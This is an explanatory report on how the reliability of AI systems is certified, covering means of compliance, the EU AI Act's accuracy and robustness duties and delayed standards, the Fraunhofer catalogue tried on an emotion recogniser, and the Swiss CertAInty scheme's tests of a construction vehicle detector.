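# Certifying the reliability of AI systems: how means of compliance are chosen and evidenced

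## What it means to certify that an AI system is reliable

Certification is written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or organisation meets stated requirements. In recent years regulators and certification companies have begun extending it to AI systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Reliability is one of the properties they most want to certify, but this is difficult because laws and standards mostly describe it in general terms. *AI Assessment in Practice*, an account of a Swiss certification scheme by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, notes that neither regulations nor technical standards clearly specify which methods and metrics to use. So for each system someone has to choose a test, set a pass mark and persuade a certifier to accept both. The process, document or technical method that an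 applicant offers for this purpose is called the "means of compliance".

### Certificates, declarations and management systems

*Conformity assessment*, an explanatory page from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), distinguishes certification from testing. A test determines some characteristic of an object. Certification comes afterwards, when an independent body gives its assurance that the object meets the requirements. A laboratory can therefore report an AI system's error rate correctly without anyone having certified the system.

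Suppliers can also make the statement themselves, which is formally called a declaration, or first-party attestation. The international electrotechnical vocabulary, in Electropedia's *first-party attestation*, advises against the term "self-certification" because readers may confuse it with the work of certification bodies, but the term is still used, as in the title of *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). A declaration may rest on excellent tests, but no outsider could have refused to sign it. Even when a third party signs, the assurance does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees, according to the ISO definition reproduced in *Attestation* by Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project.

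What the certificate covers matters just as much. *Certification of AI systems*, a 2020 German white paper by Heesen, Müller-Quade and Wrobel, distinguishes product certification, which verifies properties of the product, from process certification, which examines how a company develops, makes and introduces it. The paper recommends product certification or a mixture of the two for AI. A management-system certificate is less directly about the product. The best-known one for AI follows the standard ISO/IEC 42001, whose scope, as stated in ISO's *Information technology* (2023), is setting up, running and improving an AI management system within an organisation. A company could validly hold that certificate, keep every record the standard calls for, and still sell a system with a poor error rate.

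The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires, so the Commission has requested a new standard. AI products have a separate certification route, through bodies that work under ISO/IEC 17065, according to ISO's (2025) description of the rules for auditors of AI management systems.

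### From requirement to judgement

*Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) sets out a chain from legislation to objectives, then to means of compliance, and then to technical methods. To complete the chain, a method must produce a result, and someone must judge that result good enough for the system being certified.

In an invented example, a factory stamps metal brackets, a camera photographs each one on the conveyor, and a neural network decides whether to divert it as faulty. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on example pictures. The buyer's contract requires the system to sort brackets "with appropriate accuracy", which is about as loose as the wording for high-risk systems in Article 15 of the AI Act.

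That phrase is the requirement, but nobody can test it as it stands. The buyer, vendor and certifier turn it into the objective of showing that the camera lets through fewer than 2 in every 100 faulty brackets under the factory's normal conditions. In doing so, they choose to count missed faults rather than measure overall accuracy, because if only 1 bracket in 100 is faulty, a camera that passes every bracket is right 99 per cent of the time.

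Forster and colleagues sort means of compliance into processes the applicant must have in place, documentation, and technical methods. One of their objectives is that the applicant should define performance metrics. The means of meeting it are to define a suitable set for each high-level task, to state the performance expected on training, validation and test data, and to justify the selection. None of these three means specifies a particular metric, and an applicant could satisfy all of them on paper before running any tests. For the camera, the vendor's means of compliance might be a rule that keeps brackets from the training batches out of the test, a note explaining why missed faults are the right thing to count, and a statistical test on new brackets.

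Under this method, inspectors collect 1,000 brackets that they know to be faulty and show each to the camera once. The certifier uses the number missed to calculate an upper limit on the true miss rate at 95 per cent confidence. The minimum performance requirement is that this limit be below 2 per cent.

If the camera misses 12 of 1,000 brackets, the observed rate is 1.2 per cent and the upper limit is about 1.9 per cent, so the camera passes. If it misses 14, the observed rate of 1.4 per cent would still look acceptable, but the upper limit would be about 2.2 per cent and the camera would fail. Sample size matters even more. One miss in 100 brackets gives an observed rate of only 1 per cent but an upper limit of 4.7 per cent.

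Someone must still judge whether the evidence is adequate, and no formula can settle that. The 1,000 brackets may all have come off one press in one week, or most may have been badly bent, with hardly any having the hairline cracks that people also overlook. A miss rate of 2 per cent may be fine for brackets that hold up shelves and unacceptable for brackets that anchor seat belts, though the arithmetic is the same. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research centre, acknowledges that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It says their main aim should be to ensure that whatever the provider selects is "demonstrably appropriate", which makes certification depend mostly on the judgement of adequacy.

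### Reliability and its parts

Forster and colleagues define reliability as the consistent execution of intended functions, including under disturbance. Reliability is always relative to a set of conditions, usually called the operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving. The bracket camera's ODD might list the bracket types, the conveyor speed and a range of lamp brightness.

Within reliability, *performance* is how often or how closely the system gives the right output under ordinary conditions. The camera's 12 misses in 1,000 are a measure of performance. *Robustness* is how well performance holds when something disturbs the input, such as a failing lamp or a person trying to fool the system. Suppose the same camera misses 90 faulty brackets in 1,000 when the lamp dims by a fifth, while an older model misses 40 in bright light and 42 in dim light. The older model performs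 worse under ordinary conditions but is more robust. Which one a factory should prefer depends on how steady its lamps are. Neither measure covers out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training or test data, such as a washer that has fallen onto the belt. The sensible aim for these inputs is to catch the error, since "good bracket" and "faulty bracket" are both wrong answers.

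An *uncertainty estimate* is a number or range that the system gives to indicate how likely its output is to be wrong. Certifiers can check such numbers against the facts. A common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the system's answers into groups by stated confidence, takes the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps by group size:

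ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

If the camera gives 600 verdicts with a confidence of 0.95 and 570 are right, that group has no gap between confidence and accuracy. If it gives another 400 with a confidence of 0.90 and 320 are right, the gap for those is 0.10. They make up 40 per cent of the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.04. A poor camera can also have a low ECE. One that is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help an inspector choose which brackets to check by hand.

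In real measurements too, a system can have one of these properties without another. Denzel and colleagues trained a network to sort skin-lesion photographs into diagnostic categories, then altered the test pictures by adding the kind of grain that camera electronics produce and by changing the brightness. They ran 1,000 simulations per picture at each level of disturbance. They reported ECE and also the Brier score, which measures the error of the predicted probabilities and is zero at best.

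| Disturbance | Mean accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder noise | 0.713 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stronger brightness change | 0.711 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Both, at the stronger level | 0.675 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The first two rows show practically the same accuracy, but their confidence figures differ widely in quality, and a physician who relied on those figures would be worse off under the changed lighting. The 95 per cent interval in the last row is 0.675 plus or minus 0.35, which runs from 0.325 to 1.025, although accuracy cannot exceed 1. An interval that wide could hardly show that the classifier meets any useful goal. Denzel and colleagues, who meant the example to illustrate a workflow, state no goal for it.

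The vocabulary also differs between fields. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, uses "stability" for the response to small disturbances around the training data, "robustness" for inputs near the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD), and "generalisation" for new inputs inside the ODD that fall between the training examples. Denzel and colleagues use "robustness" to cover everything from sensor noise to deliberate attack. Two certificates could therefore both attest to robustness based on quite different tests.

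### Why the methods for ordinary software do not transfer

One obvious proposal for certifying AI is to apply the demanding checks that safety engineers already use on conventional software. Aviation offers the clearest test of this proposal because its software standard, DO-178C, lists its objectives individually.

Traceability means that an engineer can link each written requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. Full statement coverage means that the tests run every statement at least once, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains. If the bracket camera followed a hand-written rule that rejected brackets with a scratch longer than 2 millimetres and accepted the rest, a reviewer could point to the line that implements the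 2-millimetre requirement. Testing one bracket with a longer scratch and one with a shorter scratch would run both outcomes. A line that never ran under tests drawn from the requirements would be a sign of a missing test or of code that nobody had asked for.

In a neural network, no single line of code implements the 2-millimetre rule. Whatever the camera has learned about scratches is spread across thousands or millions of weights. Cofer says in the talk that neither the weights nor the individual lines of code represent design choices that an engineer could trace back to a specific requirement. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) similarly concludes that human reviewers cannot feasibly carry out the usual checks of accuracy, consistency and traceability on a model they cannot read.

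Coverage fails because it is too easy to achieve. The program that runs a network is typically a short loop that multiplies and adds, and every picture goes through all of it. One photograph of a good bracket could therefore give the bracket camera full coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can give 100 per cent coverage. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* cites an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input achieved this.

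*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) looks at a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage, and finds that full coverage is either trivial or intractable depending on the network's activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. The smooth function tanh has no branches to cover. ReLU outputs zero for any negative input, so each unit acts as an if-then switch. One picture will usually turn some units on and leave others off, which runs both sides of the line of code they share. But if each unit is counted as a separate switch, the number of on-off patterns can double with every unit, and 50 units allow about a quadrillion. A certifier would learn little about faulty brackets from either version of the criterion.

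Researchers have proposed substitutes, and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) describes measures that count neuron activity instead of lines of code. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* argues that exercising an individual neuron is less likely to bring direct benefits because engineers cannot fix in advance what it means. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study of a network for airport signs, excluded structural coverage from its scope as unrepresentative and also ran into the traceability problem.

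The older methods can still verify the code and hardware that run the trained network, but they cannot show that the network learned the right behaviour. Evidence for that has to come from the data, the training process and measured behaviour. European aviation regulators call this approach learning assurance.

### How a means of compliance gets chosen

One way to choose a means of compliance is to pick from a catalogue. The Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a German guide, lists criteria under six headings, including reliability, and has the assessor use collected evidence to argue that the system meets them. In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) applied it to an open-source program that recognises emotions in faces. They found that it gave the evaluation a useful structure but was cumbersome and slow to use. Because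 the program no longer had an active development team, they had only the existing documentation and some answers from its former developers. A catalogue lets the applicant fit the tests to the system, but the applicant can also use that freedom to choose easy tests, so the written justification deserves close scrutiny.

A recognised standard moves the choice of means of compliance to a committee. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (Winfield and Studley, 2023) points out that standards are voluntary even where compliance with the law is not, but regulators rely on them for specifications. In the EU, a product that follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal has a presumption of conformity, and the European Commission notes that the authorities must then disprove it. This gives vendors a strong incentive to use the standard,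 but it does not necessarily settle how they should test. EN 18286, which the Estonian standards body EVS describes as the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, concerns quality management, so a vendor could follow it and still have to decide how many faulty brackets to photograph.

Where neither a catalogue nor a standard fits, the applicant and the authority can negotiate a means of compliance for a single product. In aviation, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, the US Federal Aviation Administration records the agreed approach in an "issue paper", and its European counterpart uses special conditions and certification review items. Negotiated evidence can suit the system closely, and the authority helps choose it. But the next applicant may have to start again. Bezzecchi and colleagues want the authorities to publish more detailed papers for common uses, so that applicants know what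 to expect.

The bracket camera could receive the same certificate by any of these routes, so a buyer would do well to ask whether the vendor, a committee or the certifier chose the method. The buyer could also ask who set the 2 per cent threshold, and whether they set it before or after the first results came in. An independent laboratory might have run the test, or the vendor's own staff might have run it and the certifier read their report. The buyer also needs to know what the evidence leaves out, which in this case is anything about dim lamps, hairline cracks or the bracket that the factory plans to introduce next spring.

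## The EU AI Act: a legal duty of accuracy and robustness without fixed methods

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, makes reliability a legal duty for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples including CV-sorting software for recruiters, credit scoring, exam marking, robot-assisted surgery and emotion recognition. Before selling such a system, its provider (roughly, the company that markets it under its own name) must carry out a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark. Article 15 sets out the duties on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but contains no numbers.

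### What Article 15 requires and what it leaves open

The article first requires providers to design high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It does not specify what level is appropriate for a given type of system, such as a CV sorter or a surgical robot.

The Act also leaves the metric open. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a filter that picks videos for children with a system that spots shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, meaning nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. The shop may prefer high recall, meaning the system flags most of the real thieves, and accept false alarms. Overall accuracy would mislead here, as it would for the bracket camera. If 100 of 1,000 videos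 are harmful, a filter that blocks all of them and half of the harmless ones is only 55 per cent accurate, but most parents would still prefer it to a filter that passes everything and is 90 per cent accurate.

The article also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Tamponi and colleagues read this as an admission that suitable benchmarks and methods are still lacking, and they note that the Act does not settle who should create or maintain them. The provider chooses the accuracy metrics, but a further clause requires it to declare them and the accuracy levels in the instructions for use, where buyers can see them.

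The article requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible solutions, but does not specify which disturbances to test or how much performance may drop under them. For systems that go on learning after sale, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. A CV sorter that retrains on the people hired from its own shortlists would be an example.

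The last part, on attacks, is the most specific. It names threats such as poisoned training data and inputs crafted to make a model err, but a tester also needs to know how strong an attack the system should withstand. An image classifier might withstand an attacker who can change each pixel by one shade of grey and fail completely against one who can change it by eight, so a claim of resistance means little without a specified limit on the attacker's changes.

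### How a harmonised standard fills the gap

Since 1985, EU legislators have limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left technical detail to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The Commission sends a request to the recognised standards organisations, whose experts write the standard. The Commission then reviews the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. JTC 21, a joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the AI Act standards. The Commission sent its first request for them in 2023 and an amended one in 2025.

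Citation brings the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *standardisation request* for the Act, this presumption extends only to the requirements covered by the cited standard or the cited part of it. A quality management standard such as EN 18286 therefore cannot create a presumption that a system is accurate enough. A finished standard creates no presumption until the Commission cites it. If the European Parliament or a member state objects to a cited standard, the Commission may keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

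Providers may show compliance without following the standards, but they must then justify every choice themselves. Providers that do follow a standard are presumed to conform to the law, but this presumption is not direct evidence of a system's error rates.

### Self-assessment and outside bodies

Article 43, as adopted in 2024, determines who carries out the conformity assessment. For most stand-alone uses, including CV sorting, credit scoring and exam marking, the provider does it alone. The provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, then signs an EU declaration of conformity, and no outsider has to see the test results before the product goes on sale.

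Biometric systems, including emotion recognition, face a stricter rule. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the "common specifications" that the Commission issues as a substitute. Otherwise they must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. AI built into a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing procedure, with a notified body if the product law requires one. Aviation has a separate route under its own regulation.

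Without a standard, the maker of a face-recognition system has to convince an independent assessor, while the maker of a CV sorter decides for itself what "appropriate" means in Article 15. This vagueness seems to me more troubling for the CV sorter, because a market surveillance authority might review the maker's choice only after something has gone wrong.

### The position in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", published in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The change took effect on 27 July, and stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028,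 a year later than before, according to a table by the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL. The Commission also has to write guidelines, but those listed for high-risk systems in FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) cover Articles 8, 9 and 17, not Article 15.

The standards are also late. CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver them by 30 April 2025, but by that autumn they expected to finish in early 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports two decisions their Technical Board made that autumn to speed up the committee's work. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that the harmonised standards were still in development, so it had cited none of them. The Ombudsman's letter of 13 May 2026 dates that reply to 12 February.

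Tamponi and colleagues went through the documents that deal with robustness and found the following position in late 2025:

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Overview of ways to assess the robustness of neural networks | Adopted in Europe |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods, which use mathematical proof | Not adopted in Europe |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Attacks and shifts in the data | Planned |
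| AI trustworthiness framework | Robustness among several other properties | Planned |
| Two specifications | Computer vision and language processing | Planned |

The one adopted document is a technical report that surveys formal methods; statistical methods, which measure how far performance drops from an undisturbed reference set; and empirical methods, which rely on experiment and expert judgement. A provider could learn from it what kinds of test exist, but not which to run or what result to aim for. A provider should check the Official Journal for a citation before relying on any of these titles.

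### Who writes the standards

A cited standard has legal effect, so it matters who drafts it. In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated AI standard-setting. The group wanted the Commission to have consultants name their clients, and to publish the drafting experts' affiliations and the committees' minutes and working documents. The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing whom the experts worked for.

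The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September and asked, among other things, whether the Commission would write its own common specifications if the standards proved deficient. In its reply, the Commission described standardisation as a private activity based on consensus. Seven of its officials followed JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and about a dozen had reviewed the full set of drafts in February 2025. The Commission accepted that it must check finished standards against the law, but said it had no power to interfere with their technical content as long as they met the legal requirements. On the Commission's account, the committee therefore chooses the robustness metric, since that choice is technical content.

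The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case page, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Ombudsman's news item two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed. The request extends to the organisations that develop them.

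Even the finished texts can be hard to obtain, because the standards bodies hold copyright in them. In March 2024, the European Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards and overturned the Commission's refusal to release some (Euronews, 2024). The Commission has also proposed replacing the regulation that governs European standardisation, a proposal that Adach (2026) welcomes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

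### Should robustness standards be general or specific?

Even if the committee finishes its work and the Commission cites a robustness standard, providers will know what to test only if the standard is specific enough. Tamponi and colleagues argue that a standard written for all AI systems cannot provide that guidance.

They start from the common idea that a robust model is one whose output changes little when its input changes little. Testing this requires specifying which input changes count, which outputs matter and how much change is acceptable, all of which depend on where the system will operate. They therefore distinguish "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, such as recall, from "robustness to what", the set of disturbances it must withstand. The use case, the data and the type of model determine which disturbances matter, such as blur for photographs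 or typing errors for text.

Their main illustration compares two studies of neural networks that look for disease in medical images. In the first, researchers subjected a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides to six kinds of deliberate attack, each at three strengths. In the second, developers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays to see whether it coped with a different population. Both teams reported AUROC before and after the disturbance. AUROC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Either test would satisfy a standard that required only the drop in AUROC under disturbance, although the test on American X-rays does not measure resistance to attack.

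The comparison shows that the word "robustness" leaves much undefined, but it is weaker evidence that the two systems need different standards. Patients and equipment differ between hospitals whatever the disease, and if someone might tamper with tissue slides, someone might also tamper with X-rays. The comparison could equally support a general standard that requires both tests for any network that reads medical images, or even for any image classifier.

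In its brief on the AI Act, the JRC favours a small number of "horizontal" requirements, which apply across sectors, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. The committee has already missed its deadline with mostly general standards, and writing a separate one for each high-risk use would surely take longer. Providers whose product fell between two domains would meanwhile have no standard to follow.

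However, under the same brief, the general requirements should also be clear and prescriptive enough for specific applications. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible. They also cite the Commission's request, which calls for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. They propose a layered approach in which general standards would fix principles and vocabulary, and domain standards would list the likely disturbances. The standards organisations would run a repository of current tests and benchmarks, and providers could propose additions.

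The repository would keep pace with research better than a standard can, but its contents would only be informative. A provider who took a test from it would gain no presumption of conformity and would still have to argue that the test was adequate. The layered scheme also leaves open how much loss of performance is tolerable, which is the hardest number to set. A general standard can require providers to name and justify a metric, a disturbance and a tolerated loss. But how much loss is tolerable in a tuberculosis screen is a medical judgement, so either a domain standard or an assessor has to set the limit.

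### The Fraunhofer catalogue in use

Until the standards are available, providers can use private schemes, such as a Swiss one built on the Act's requirements, or published catalogues. In February 2025, Autischer and colleagues tried one such catalogue, from Fraunhofer, on the emotion recogniser in RIOT, an art installation. A webcam films a visitor watching a riot on screen, and software classifies the visitor's face as angry, fearful, calm or surprised. The classification determines how the film continues.

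Under the catalogue, the assessor first describes the system and defines its boundary, which here included only the part that receives a centred picture of a face and returns an emotion. After giving an overview of the system's life cycle, the assessor analyses how much harm a failure would cause in each of the catalogue's six dimensions (the "protection requirements analysis"). The researchers rated reliability as medium, because misreading a face spoils the experience without doing major harm, and safety as low. These ratings depend on how the system is used, so the same network would presumably need new ratings in a psychiatric clinic.

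For each dimension that needs closer study, the assessor analyses the risks and sets objectives, then criteria for meeting them, then measures. With a face reader, the risk might be that it fails in a dark gallery. The objective would be stable performance in poor light, the criterion a minimum accuracy on darkened pictures, and the measures extra training on such pictures followed by a test. The assessor then argues from this evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Finally, the assessor compares the dimensions to find conflicts, such as a gain in reliability that weakens data protection, and bases the certification decision on this comparison.

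RIOT did not pass. Of the two dimensions they examined, the researchers judged that reliability could be certified once testing and documentation improved, but that fairness could not be certified without significant further work. Nobody had disclosed which trained model the installation used, so the researchers assumed it was the standard network from EmoPy, the open-source package behind the installation.

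They complain that some of the catalogue's questions nearly duplicate others and that there is little guidance on how to answer them. The questions concern documentation and never address the code directly, which helps a company with secrets to protect but makes a project that consists only of code almost impossible to assess. Autischer and colleagues also compared two alternatives without applying them. The first, a white paper by TÜV Austria and Johannes Kepler University Linz, covers the technology in more depth, but the full catalogue behind it is not public. The second, a guide by five European audit institutions, groups its questions by topic and so repeats itself less, but it seems to require more expertise from the auditor.

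### A second attempt, with a system that could change

The same three researchers then rebuilt the recogniser to fix the problems the assessment had found. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes a baseline meant to reproduce the EmoPy network, and then an enhanced model with more layers, a new training procedure and an additional set of face pictures. They also labelled the pictures by gender, race and age group, and trained on copies altered with blur, noise, dim light and simulated head coverings.

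| Measure | Baseline | Enhanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The most useful finding was that the baseline gave all four emotions practically the same probability, even when its top choice was correct. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, and the maximum for four options is about 1.386. The accuracy figures in the documentation did not show this, and the researchers found it only by running the model. This is a good argument against certifying from documents alone.

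According to the study, the enhanced model met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. Its accuracy exceeded a minimum threshold of 60 per cent, but the study gives no reason for choosing that figure. The choice matters little for an art installation, but the provider of a product under Article 15 would have to justify why that level of accuracy was "appropriate".

The improvement is also hard to measure. The baseline's accuracy comes from validation pictures in two datasets and the enhanced model's from test pictures in an enlarged collection of three, so some of the 14-point gain may come from easier pictures. And the baseline may be a poor stand-in for the original EmoPy network, which had 15,640 trainable parameters by the researchers' earlier count, about nine times as many as the rebuilt version.

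Higher confidence is not necessarily better, either. The baseline was badly underconfident, with an accuracy of about 54 per cent and a confidence of 27 per cent. The enhanced model is right 68 per cent of the time with a confidence of 79 per cent. If 79 per cent is the average confidence over the whole test set, the model is overconfident by about 10 points, and its expected calibration error must be at least 0.10, because that error cannot be smaller than the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap is smaller than the baseline's, but overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence for anyone who trusts the number. The study counts the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability and does not report calibration error.

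The robustness results have a similar weakness. Accuracy stayed above 66 per cent under every alteration except blur, where it fell to 54.89 per cent, below the study's threshold. The researchers accepted this because the operator of an installation can keep the camera in focus. But the test used the same types of alteration as the training, so it gives little evidence of how the system would handle unforeseen disturbances. On fairness, accuracy was 3.56 points higher for women than for men and differed by up to 7.85 points between racial groups, and the researchers called both gaps acceptable. For people over 70, accuracy was only 45.61 per cent. The researchers found no more training pictures for that group and noted that older visitors were not the main audience, but they conceded that the problem would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses.

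### Why the result does not prove compliance

The researchers say that this outcome does not amount to compliance with the AI Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue predates the final Act and is not a harmonised standard, so following it creates no presumption of conformity. It is also not the legal assessment procedure that leads to an EU declaration of conformity. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. The trial covered two of six dimensions, and the people who built the system also assessed it.

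Article 43 would also require a notified body to assess a commercial version of this recogniser if its makers could not yet apply harmonised standards or common specifications, however carefully they had completed the catalogue. Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes, regardless of a system's accuracy or any assessment by a notified body.

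## The CertAInty scheme: from legal text to tests of a vehicle detector

The Fraunhofer catalogue largely leaves the applicant to find the actual tests. A Swiss project called CertAInty tried to supply them. According to ZHAW's *certAInty*, the project's official record, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and CertX, a certification company in Fribourg, worked on it from November 2022 to December 2024. It had a budget of 753,657 Swiss francs and funding from the Swiss innovation agency Innosuisse. The skin-lesion classifier described earlier came from the same project. Denzel and colleagues wrote that existing schemes, including Fraunhofer's, describe processes in detail but remain "rather vague" about evaluating a system with concrete technical methods.

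### From 38 documents to a working checklist

The team began with 38 documents, including the AI Act (then a draft), standards from ISO/IEC and the engineering association IEEE, guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, and a German standardisation roadmap. They drew the objectives and each objective's means of compliance from these documents.

The first version covered only reliability and transparency, as Billeter, Brunner and colleagues, in *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, describe. Forster and colleagues give the counts for a later version with more aspects:

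| Aspect | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 44 objectives, 156 means | 36 objectives, 105 means |
| Transparency | 29 objectives, 100 means | 29 objectives, 53 means |
| Human oversight | none yet | 62 objectives, 65 means |
| Cybersecurity | none yet | 5 objectives, 17 means |
| Safety | none yet | 2 objectives, 6 means |
| General | none yet | 5 objectives, 14 means |

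Denzel and colleagues counted more than 230 objectives in 2024, far more than either column contains. Such totals depend on how finely someone divides a requirement, so they are a poor measure of how demanding the scheme is. The distribution of objectives across topics is more informative. Safety has only two, which seems few for a system that might keep excavators away from people, although a certifier could also apply the established safety standards for machinery. Fairness and privacy had none yet.

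The applicant first rates the system's risk as minimal, limited or high, and the certifier checks the rating. The rating determines how rigorous the assessment will be. The checklist is a project in Jira, a commercial program for tracking tasks. Each objective is an entry with its means of compliance listed beneath it, and each entry records the phase of the system's life, the risk level, the source document and whether someone has approved it. For a new customer, the certifier copies this base project and adapts it to the system. The remaining steps, shown in the project poster *certAInty* (Denzel, Forster and colleagues, 2025), are to select the relevant objectives, assess the customer's compliance and issue the certificate.

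The team also built a software pipeline that either the developer or the certifier can use to run the technical tests. When a developer changes the model's code or data, the pipeline retrains the model, reruns the tests and stores the results with a version number. Certificates for AI need this repeated testing because tests of an earlier model are weak evidence about a retrained one. However, the pipeline can only repeat tests that someone has put into it.

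### How 95 methods became 50

The team collected 95 technical methods and more than 55 metrics for reliability from the research literature, then selected 50 methods and 35 metrics for trials. Forster and colleagues also give 95 as the total number of methods for all aspects, including transparency and security, so there may have been fewer for reliability alone.

Billeter and colleagues required a method to be relevant to the intended applications and practical for certification in its running time, the information it needs and the amount of computation it uses. A certifier cannot use a method that requires training data the customer refuses to share. The amount of computation also matters, as the 1,000 simulations per picture for the skin-lesion classifier suggest.

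None of the criteria, however, covers whether a method detects the failures that matter in use. Relevance comes closest, but a fog simulation is relevant to a building site even if it doesn't affect a detector the way real fog does. Selecting methods by running time could even favour weaker tests. Billeter and colleagues mention the fast gradient sign method, which attacks a network by changing every pixel once, by a small amount, in the direction that most increases the error. Repeating this step many times takes longer but usually finds more failures. The team could have introduced known faults to check how well the methods find them, for instance by training one detector without any pictures of muddy vehicles and seeing which methods exposed the gap.

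In its news release, ZHAW calls the result "an optimized and validated selection", but the researchers were more cautious. Denzel and colleagues wrote that the suitability of such methods for real-world systems is "barely known", mostly because researchers test new algorithms on idealised data. Public toolboxes implement many of the methods, and the CertAInty pipeline relies on five of these toolboxes. According to Forster and colleagues, developers built such toolboxes largely without regard to regulation, so their suitability for showing compliance is "not entirely clear".

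### Four areas of reliability

The scheme assesses reliability in four areas, three of which depend on how an input relates to the operational design domain (ODD).

*Regular inputs* have only small, everyday disturbances, such as slight camera noise. The applicant must show that the data cover the ODD, set performance targets, and check that the model generalises to new data of the same kind. *Disturbed inputs*, which the scheme calls the robustness case, are harder but still expected, such as pictures taken in heavy rain. The applicant looks for weak points and tests the model against deliberate attacks as well as natural disturbances. For *inputs outside the domain*, the applicant mainly has to detect them before they cause an error. The fourth area is *uncertainty*, where the applicant chooses metrics such as the calibration error, estimates the system's uncertainty, and plans what should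 happen when it is high.

The applicant's description of the ODD therefore determines how hard the tests are. If it includes heavy fog, a vehicle detector must find vehicles in heavy fog; otherwise, the detector only needs to recognise that conditions are unsuitable. Excluding heavy fog is reasonable for a site that stops work in it, but a certifier would have to compare the written ODD with how the site operates.

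### A detector for construction vehicles

Billeter and colleagues demonstrated the scheme on a "hypothetical real-life use case", a system that finds vehicles in pictures of construction sites. Their detector was YOLOv5, a widely used network that draws a box around each object and labels it in a single pass. The pictures came from three collections in Roboflow 100, a crowdsourced benchmark. Together, the collections had 12,963 pictures and about 15,000 labelled vehicles of seven types.

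The researchers used 85 per cent of the pictures for training, 10 per cent for validation and 5 per cent (about 650 pictures) for the final test, with the same mix of vehicles in each part. The test pictures came from the same three collections as the training pictures, so the scores indicate how the detector would do on similar pictures. Results could be quite different at a new site with a different camera.

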